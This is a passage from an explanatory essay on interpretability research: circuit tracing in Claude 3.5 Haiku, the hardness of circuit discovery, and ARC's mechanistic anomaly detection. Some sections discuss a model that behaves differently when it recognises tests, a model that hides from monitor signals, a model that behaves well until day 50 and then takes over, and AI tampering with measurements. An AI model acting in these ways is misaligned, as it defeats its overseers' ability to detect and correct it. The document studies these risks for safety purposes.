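Recurrent networks vary in a similar way. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of them trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks which performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. If this is also true of the second-largest task, labelling all 16 neurons in one of ARC's networks might reveal little about another that started from different random weights. ARC partly allows for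 this in its challenge, saying that a good method should work on average over networks trained from different starting points.

### One explanation for many networks

Different algorithms can also have something in common. Clock addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a collection of things with a suitable rule for combining any two of them into a third. Shuffles of a pack of cards are another example. Doing one shuffle after another amounts to a third shuffle, although the order matters, unlike in clock addition. Researchers have trained small networks to combine the members of various groups, and by 2024 there were two different published explanations of how the networks do this.

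In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) looked inside such networks, with one layer of neurons. They found structure that both earlier explanations had missed and used it to give a more complete account, which they describe as a step towards unifying the two. In particular, the networks are approximately *equivariant* in each input. On a clock, this would mean that moving one input forward by an hour moves the network's internal result forward by an hour too, whatever the other input is.

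They then turned their explanation into a compact proof of the kind Gross and colleagues developed, and used it to confirm that the explanation applies to a large fraction of the networks they trained. This is much better evidence than a convincing description of one network. The proof also identifies networks for which the explanation fails to give a useful guarantee, which a researcher collecting examples could easily have overlooked.

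### A rule that the network never learned

In the clock and second-largest-number examples, researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute. In February 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published two challenges in which they did not. In the second, a small transformer takes two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs "true" or "false". Casper labelled the training examples using a secret rule and asked people to find both the rule and the network's mechanism.

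There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so one can draw everything the network does as a picture, with a row for each x, a column for each y, and red for "true" or blue for "false". Casper's rule combined three inequalities, whose boundaries in the picture are two curves and the straight line x + y = 133. Training used about half of the inputs, and the network's answers match the rule on 98.6% of all inputs.

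Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found a mechanism but no sign of the inequalities. In their explanation, the network looks up a number for x and a number for y, adds them, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It does this twice, with different lists of numbers, and outputs "true" if both totals pass. The neurons do little more than combine the two checks. The lists don't follow a formula, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had essentially memorised the picture in compressed form.

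They tested this with causal scrubbing, and performance fell by only about four percentage points. They also argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's rule from the network, because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted the solution but marked it "solved" with an asterisk. He thought the network labelled points by interpolating from nearby ones instead of developing "an interesting, coherent internal algorithm". He still wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered around the curved boundaries.

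A few months later, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* offered a different explanation of the same network. In the picture, each row is either a single colour or changes colour once or twice. The proposed mechanism builds these rows from simple operations, such as "paint the whole row red" or "paint the right-hand part blue". Some neurons seem to perform these operations. Four chosen neurons out of the network's 1,024 reproduce 98.7% of its answers when all the others are switched off.

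This explanation also accounts for some of the mistakes. After the attention layer, a simple classifier can recover x from the activations every time but y only 78% of the time. The activations therefore identify the row exactly but the column only approximately, so the network can choose the right colours for a row and still change colour in slightly the wrong place. As expected, it makes no mistakes in rows of one colour, some in rows with one change, and more in rows with two.

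The two explanations overlap. A neuron that paints the right-hand part of a row blue must be active when a number that depends on the row, plus a number that increases towards the right, is above zero. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described the same kind of check. The disagreement is partly about whether to call the lists of numbers memorised data or a rough version of a rule, and some evidence supports the second view. For one neuron that paints the right-hand part of a row blue, the two numbers add up to roughly the same total all along Casper's line x + y = 133, as they would if the network had approximately learned that boundary.

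But the explanations also disagree about facts. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought attention did nothing interesting, because fixing it at its average left 92.9% of the answers unchanged. The later post found that letting two of the eight attention heads vary again raised this to 98.9%, and suggested that these heads pass on the value of y.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* acknowledges that such questions are hard to settle. If its explanation is correct and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing. The main check on the new explanation was a transformer with weights set by hand to use a similar mechanism, which reproduced Casper's rule perfectly. This shows that the mechanism could work but not that the trained network uses it, which is also the difficulty with ARC's 22 neurons. In a reply, Casper found the case for the new explanation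 compelling and thought the differences between the two explanations would make an interesting case study.

On either account, the network contains at most a rough approximation to the rule that produced its training data. Looking inside it for "x + y is above 133" is like looking for the diamond in the SmartVault's predictor, except that here the exact concept may not be there. A search could still appear to succeed, because a flexible mapping could recover x perfectly and y fairly well from the activations, then add them and compare the total with 133 itself.

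## Explaining what a large language model does

One picture can show everything Casper's network does, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts. So researchers usually take one prompt and try to explain why the model produced one particular word of its response.

Anthropic published a widely used method for this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced software for using the method on open models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the method as a key tool for analysing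 circuits.

### Building a graph of one response

Researchers begin by training a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, which they call a *cross-layer transcoder*. Its units are known as features, in the hope that each represents one property of the text. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neurons there and at every later layer. At layer 3, for example, the features' activations a₃ and the copy ŷ₃ of the neurons' output are

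a₃ = J(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, each E and D is a grid of learned weights, and J sets any value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises active features as well as errors in the copy. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

If the transcoder replaces all the neuron layers at once, its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct these errors for a particular prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record how its attention layers weighted the earlier words, along with the factors it used to rescale its activations. They hold both fixed, then add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and word. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that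 prompt. The method guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With these quantities fixed, a feature's total before the threshold is a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activation times a weight. An *attribution graph* displays these sums, with a node for each active feature, each word of the prompt, each likely output and each correction. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has a total of 5. A "Dallas" feature contributes 3 (an activation of 2 times a weight of 1.5), a "state" feature contributes 1, and a correction contributes 1. The correction is an *error node*, which has no label and no inputs, so a fifth of what activates "Texas" remains unexplained.

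Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To find the important ones, researchers ignore the signs of the contributions, rescale those entering each node to add up to 1, and multiply the shares along each path to the output. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half of the node that leads to "Austin", this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.3. Researchers can typically drop the least influential nodes, about nine in ten, and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

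Researchers then label the remaining features and combine those with similar roles into *supernodes*. When a small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce every grouping they needed.

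### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built, features for Dallas feed a group for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed another group, which pushes the model towards naming a capital. Both groups feed features that push the model towards "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here, alongside a memorised shortcut.

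This explanation describes the replacement model, so they tested it on Haiku itself. After settling the labels and groups, they suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made Haiku continue with words that weren't capitals.

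They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gave them a group of features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features. They had to activate them more strongly when the replacement wasn't a US state, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

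A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't lead to Sacramento, so the swap is good evidence that Haiku uses something like a variable for the state. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the graph. Researchers usually try the intervention at several layers and report the largest effect. They also hold earlier layers at the values they have set, so some of the predicted effects on other features are guaranteed to appear. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's final output.

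*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers count a transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the original's. Two different mechanisms with the same outputs would then count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might not share the original's mechanism. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and making the transcoder match every layer, not just the final answer.

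A cross-layer transcoder's graph may not match the steps the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produces a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does strengthen "Copenhagen" step by step, this graph would not show it.

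### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these cases describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One case is a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". The researchers found planning features like these in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

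Some of what is missing comes from reconstruction error. Normalised error was 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder and 11.5% for the largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on a small 18-layer model. Without corrections, the 18-layer replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors can also be concentrated where an explanation would be most useful. When Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

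Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or words rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt. In a chain of four steps where each node gets 95% of its input from the previous node and 5% from an error, completeness is 0.95, but the replacement score is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

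*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports very similar figures, about 0.95 and 0.8, for transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The scores are high, but both models are small. The scores also measure influence within a local replacement model, so a graph could score well and still show the wrong mechanism.

Interventions test the mechanism more directly. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew significantly over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs were better at ranking effects. Their estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with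 the measured effects of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which features matter than for estimating how much they matter several layers later.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The omission is worse for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter of the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features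 and to add this information to the graphs.

Inactive features can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph includes only features that are on. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works when a researcher already suspects what is missing.

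### From one prompt to a whole distribution

We can't tell from the Dallas graph how often Haiku reasons in two steps about other cities. This is hard to find out partly because different features can do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders also had narrower features, so increasing a transcoder's size reduces reconstruction error but makes it harder to generalise from one graph to another.

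Arithmetic is a useful exception because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one set of features in Haiku works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, while another estimates that the total is around 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to itself for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself for the last digit would have given 92.

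The researchers could interpret most of the connections when they looked only at features active on these sums. They couldn't interpret most of them across ordinary text, partly because large weights often connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. The full set of sums also exposed labelling mistakes. The researchers had thought from ordinary text that one feature meant "the total ends in 5", but it responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

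An explanation of how a model does a task can fail when the task changes slightly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

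Long responses cause similar trouble. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests a simpler method, which switches off or replaces a model's components one at a time to see which ones matter. In one test, 24 components seemed to recover 2.42 times as much of an effect on a single token as random components, but the result didn't replicate on separate examples. When the score covered a whole sequence of tokens, the method couldn't identify a circuit already known to exist.

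### AI systems that label the graphs

Grouping features by hand takes so long that researchers can examine only a few graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features from their descriptions. Its groups were as interpretable as those made by people, according to automated measures. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas question, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Patel et al. also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had another model flag the ones worth a person's attention.

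*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. It records what activates each feature and which outputs the feature affects, groups features with similar profiles, and has a language model describe the groups and check the descriptions. This makes it feasible to compare many prompts, which a person studying one graph can't do. But any errors in the graph carry over to the descriptions. If the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the original model, even perfect labels will describe only the transcoder's mechanism.

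A fair test of AI interpreters needs networks whose workings are already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides 84 circuits from transformers built to follow known programs, with 163 labelled components. An agent receives a circuit and must determine what each component does, so the task tests whether it can label components correctly but not whether it can find the relevant components in a network.

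### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find a circuit. They considered networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons, which transformers also contain. They call a set of neurons a *sufficient circuit* if it still gives the network's output with all the others removed.

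Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on which inputs it has to cover. The XOR network from earlier outputs "yes" if A − 2B is above 0.5. For the input (1, 0), neuron A is sufficient alone, because B is 0. For (1, 1), A alone gives 2, so the output is "yes" when it should be "no". Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit *local* if it works for particular known inputs and *global* if it works for every possible input.

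Suppose we want to know whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most ten neurons for one input. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but even a network with 1,000 neurons has far too many sets of ten to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the general problem, where the size limit can be any number, is *NP-complete*. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve it for every network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size.

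The global problem is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it doesn't fail on any input. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

Other common searches are also NP-complete for a single input, such as finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activations, copied from another input, produce that other input's output. For most of the problems, the proofs make it very unlikely that there is an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with something that stays small, such as the number of layers, and which could therefore still be practical. For several of them, the proofs also rule out efficient algorithms that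 guarantee a circuit close to the smallest, or that find the smallest with high probability.

A more modest goal, which is easy to achieve, is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a *quasi-minimal* circuit. This is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron that we know it needs. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put back the last one removed. This takes at most one run per neuron, assuming the output would change by the time we had removed them all. The circuit may still include many neurons that do nothing useful, and removing neurons in a different order may give a different circuit.

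Many practical methods resemble this procedure. *MechRL* (2026), for example, trains an agent to remove some of the roughly 32,000 connections in a graph of GPT-2 small while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a fast method of this kind can find a working circuit but can't be expected to find the smallest one in general. This would explain why circuit searches often give useful but conflicting results.

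These hardness results don't prove that people can't explain the networks they train, because the results are about the worst case and a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. They are more hopeful about asking easier questions. They also note that researchers can translate the local problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well despite its worst-case difficulty.

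The results also concern finding a small circuit in a finished network. ARC hopes to build its explanations during training and doesn't require them to be small, so these proofs don't directly rule out its plan. The Dallas graph can also be informative without being the smallest possible one.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether partial explanations like these are steps towards understanding the whole model or are themselves the most useful goal. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes the second view, which Nanda presented in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes judging research by its results on safety-related tasks and trying the simplest methods first.

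Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the direction.

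*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* answers that people who don't know why a method works won't know when it will stop working. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. In the Sonnet case, for example, subtracting a direction might cause bad behaviour as a side effect instead of revealing what the model would do outside a test. Nanda's team acknowledges that ruling this out is a core difficulty.

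The pragmatic researchers also argue that ambitious work lacks a good way to measure progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and think they learned too little from reducing reconstruction error, because nobody knew what a given error meant for practical use. They learned more by testing whether classifiers built from the autoencoders' features handled unfamiliar data better, and found that they mostly didn't.

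*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that ambitious work has demanding tests of its own, such as causal scrubbing, or replacing activations with guesses based on their labels. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. That leaves plenty of room for progress, but it also means those versions can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests in the meantime.

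Nanda's team also considers near-complete reverse engineering a long way off. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction.

In reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress on small circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Juana and the mango. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neuron layers. A newer approach explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it requires training new models to have few connections, so it doesn't yet explain existing models. Parts chosen at random from the new models are also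 much less interpretable than the published circuits. ARC's AlgZoo is a stricter test because an explanation has to account for a network's accuracy.

### Whether an explanation could be short enough

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a person can fully understand an advanced model. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a model could be compressed by more than a billion to one, they argue, a vastly smaller model could probably do the same job.

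This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but a person might not need to know everything at once. They could look up the details relevant to each question, as they would in a library. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* rejects this reply, arguing that to be certain of an answer, one would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would again require all the detail.

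An explanation could aim for good evidence instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks it is hard in practice because parts of the model compensate for one another, and that the result would hardly differ from pragmatic work. ARC's standard avoids the limit on length in another way, because an algorithm uses the explanation and no person has to read it.

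Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They favour finding and changing patterns across many neurons, the method researchers also used to reveal Sonnet's behaviour. A supporter of ambitious work replied in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that if developers use such patterns as a signal for correcting a model, they make the model more likely to hide what the signal detects. The supporter expects a deeper understanding to be more robust because developers could find and fix the cause of a problem.

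Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation keeps common patterns and loses rare cases, where the risks often are. Pruning the graph for one acronym from 236 nodes to 55, for example, lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. A more serious problem is that a graph of an ordinary prompt wouldn't include a mechanism that only unusual prompts activate. Once someone has found an unusual prompt, they can build a new graph for it, but that graph may not explain much. The graph for the scrambled request for malware consisted mostly of error nodes.

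## Using an explanation to locate something people care about

An explanation of what a model does might make it easier to translate what the model represents. Someone worried about the diamond would normally start with the concept and search the network for a mapping to it. In late 2022 ARC proposed starting instead with a regularity people have noticed in a model's outputs, finding an explanation of why the model produces it, and using that explanation to recognise whatever causes the regularity.

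The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) applies this to the diamond in the vault. When a predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear undisturbed, millions of pixels in its output stay consistent from frame to frame, and several cameras show the same object from different angles. If researchers could explain how the weights produce this very specific pattern in videos without tampering, they could check whether the explanation also holds for a new video, without first finding a "diamond" variable.

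### Finding gliders without knowing what they are

ARC worked through the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

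The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. It does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and name it a "glider", but they don't know what it consists of.

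They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would report. The scientists can inspect this computation, but they don't know what it represents. They want to explain why the model produces so many A-B patterns.

The simplest argument treats every cell as independent of the others at every step. With 10% of cells alive, the chance of exactly two live neighbours is 0.149 and the chance of exactly three is 0.033. The chance that a cell is alive one step later is therefore

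0.1 × (0.149 + 0.033) + 0.9 × 0.033 ≈ 0.048

This is correct because the starting cells are independent. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.75% after two steps and almost nothing soon after, which is far too low. Live cells come in clumps after the first step, and some stable clumps stay alive indefinitely. For the scientists, the main failure is that the argument treats A and B as independent, so it predicts no extra A-B patterns.

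We can improve the argument by adding a sequence of events in which the five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid, nothing blocks their path, and the rules carry the glider through A and, 100 steps later, through B. ARC puts the chance that a glider appears in the right place at about 0.004%. We can get this figure by multiplying the probability that five particular cells are all alive, which is 0.1⁵ or 0.001%, by four, because a glider cycles through four arrangements and any of them will do. The independence argument implies that most other cells soon die, so the path is probably clear.

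The predicted rate of A-B patterns is now about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate expected from coincidence but less than half the observed rate. ARC points out that the argument has errors in both directions, because it leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the amount of debris.

The scientists can now build a glider detector. When a new A-B pattern occurs, they check whether the steps of the argument held in that run of the model. If the five cells appeared and nothing interfered with them, the pattern counts as a glider. Otherwise it was a coincidence or had some other cause.

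In reply to a reader in 2022, Christiano wrote that the scientists never need to understand the argument, as long as their method uses the model's internals. They also don't need to label difficult cases, the step where training a reporter goes wrong. They need only a regularity and a set of cases they are confident contain almost no tampering.

The method depends on both of ARC's bets, that explanations exist and that finding them is feasible. Finding an explanation looks easy in the glider example because we already know the rules of the game and what a glider is. In 2022 ARC called finding explanations "quite difficult" and thought there was a good chance it would prove impossible.

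### When a pattern has several causes

A realistic explanation would include several ways for the pattern to arise. In ARC's illustration, a glider travels from A to B on 0.004% of steps, both sensors fire by coincidence on 0.0001%, and an "acorn", a small pattern that grows for a long time, sets off both on 0.000001%. An explanation that includes all three covers every A-B pattern, so a detector based on it would classify every such pattern as a glider.

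More precisely, the scientists want to know why B follows A *more often than chance*, and coincidences contribute nothing to that excess. With these figures, gliders account for about 99.98% of the excess and acorns for about 0.02%.

To exclude the acorns, the scientists set a threshold, such as 99.9% of the excess. They then consider every version of the explanation that leaves out some causes but still accounts for at least that much. If any such version fails to cover a new case, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. They would flag an acorn, because they can leave acorns out and still account for 99.98% of the excess. They wouldn't flag an ordinary glider, because no version without gliders comes close to the threshold.

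More generally, suppose there are N separate causes with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and bad causes contribute at most a fraction ε of the total. A set of causes is "plausibly good" if

total probability of the set ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

and a new case passes only if every plausibly good set covers it. Nobody has to know which causes are bad, only that bad ones are rare in the training cases.

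The rule can also flag good cases. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally common mechanisms keep diamonds looking stable on camera. We could leave out any one of them and still meet the threshold, so the rule would flag every case. ARC considers false alarms like this manageable, because people could choose a smaller ε if the training set were clean enough.

### Gliders from an unusual source

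A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. If a gun forms, its gliders can set off A and then B, and most people would say that gliders caused those patterns. But the explanation started with five cells appearing in the initial grid, which isn't how these gliders arose, so the detector would flag them. ARC calls this an appropriate judgment for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. They may not be able to fix the detector by adding guns to the training set, because guns might occur only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people labelling the examples.

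ARC's proposed solution uses the two sensors. The gun and the glider both cause A and B to fire, but the glider is the *latest common cause*, the last event that leads to both firings. To pick out the glider, the scientists restrict which arguments can count against a new case. An argument must explain the excess of A-B patterns in training, and why A and B each fired in the new case. The scientists flag the case only if some such argument does not cover the A-B pattern in the new case.

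Suppose a gun produced the glider. To explain why B fired, an argument has to include a glider passing through A and meeting no debris. To explain the training cases, it has to include the fact that such a glider produces an A-B pattern. Together these facts explain the new case, so the case passes. If two separate gliders had hit A and B 100 steps apart, an argument could explain each firing without connecting them, and the scientists would flag the case.

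| What happens | Would ARC's proposal count it as a glider? |
|---|---|
| A gun emits a glider, which travels from A to B | Hopefully |
| A machine clears debris out of a glider's way | Hopefully |
| A glider hits debris and starts to fall apart, but more debris restores it | Probably not |
| A glider passes A and crashes, and a new one forms nearby and reaches B | No |
| One glider passes through A and another through B | No |

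ARC was not sure this would work. A correlation is a property of many cases, so it isn't obvious what it means to explain one in a single case. ARC thought it could make sense of this for cumulant propagation, but didn't know whether the idea would extend to other kinds of explanation.

### Splitting an argument into special cases

Searching over many arguments creates a more basic problem. In a new run where an ordinary glider flies from A to B, the scientists could pick any ten other cells that were alive at the start. Only one starting grid in ten billion has all ten alive. They could then split the glider argument into one part for grids where all ten are alive and another for all other grids. The second part explains almost every A-B pattern in training but doesn't cover the new run, so the scientists would flag the run. They could find ten such cells in any run, so they would flag every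 run.

Logic allows this kind of split because an argument can include an assumption it never uses. Looking for the simplest explanation might rule out such splits, but ARC doubted this would always work and preferred to change the rules for which cases an argument covers. For example, an argument could still cover a case that violates one of its assumptions, provided the reasoning never uses that assumption. A glider's flight doesn't depend on ten cells far from its path, so the restricted argument would cover the new run.

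Alternatively, the scientists could settle on one explanation and allow only versions that delete parts of it. The original explanation doesn't mention the ten cells, so deleting parts can't produce a version that singles them out. ARC found both approaches plausible but had worked out neither. As with flexible mappings, researchers who have enough freedom in choosing an argument can reach any verdict they like.

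### Telling a safe diamond from a fake one

ARC calls the general method *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It can therefore flag an ordinary input, and it need not flag a strange one.

Suppose the vault's predictor simulates atoms and light. The picture of the diamond normally stays the same because its atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light into the camera. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the light no longer comes from the diamond, so the explanation fails. It also fails if the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, because the diamond's atoms don't stay in place. It fails even if the fake is a perfect replica, since the picture then stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond carefully.

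ARC applies the same reasoning to strawberries. People notice that a certain shape, colour, smell and flavour tend to occur together, and the explanation involves how strawberries grow and keep their properties. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should therefore count, but an atom-by-atom replica should not, since a copying machine is the reason its properties occur together. ARC first thought that excluding the replica was a bug but became convinced it was right. However, someone who labelled a unit "strawberry" because it responds to a certain arrangement of atoms would count the replica, so the label and the explanation could both be correct and still pick out different things.

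In the vault example, a clever defence is the equivalent of the glider gun. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the training videos, a plan that stops a thief keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, and researchers might flag it along with the tampering. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver argued that the important cases are typically those where we want things done for unusual reasons. A pressure plate under the diamond could act as a second sensor. Whether no thief comes or the system stops one, the diamond's safety is the latest common cause of a normal picture and a normal plate reading, but if a thief fakes both, the thief is their common cause.

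The method might also catch a model that behaves well during training but plans to stop later. In a 2023 podcast interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Daniel Filan described a model that plans to behave until day 50 and then take over. Xu replied that if training covers only 40 days, any explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include that its check for "before day 50" always returned true. On day 50 the check returns false, so researchers could stop the model without knowing what it was about to do.

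But the same rule would flag a harmless model that checks the year and has never seen 2024. Xu thought researchers could tolerate these false alarms if new cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, because after a million clean cases, something new should turn up only about once in a million. Real deployment keeps producing new situations, but Xu hoped a model would usually handle them with the same kinds of reasoning as before. Filan worried that if we describe reasoning abstractly enough for that to be true, a model that is always waiting for its chance to take over would also count as doing the same thing on day 50 as on day 1.

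### What experiments have found

Nobody can test ARC's full proposal yet, because it needs explanations that nobody knows how to produce. Researchers have instead built cases where a model can produce similar outputs in either a normal or an abnormal way, and tried to tell the two apart with simpler methods.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run code that may change it. The program then measures the vault's shine and hardness and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears in the printed contents. A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the remaining two measurements. The task is to spot programs where all three measurements look right but the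 diamond is gone, without any labelled examples of this.

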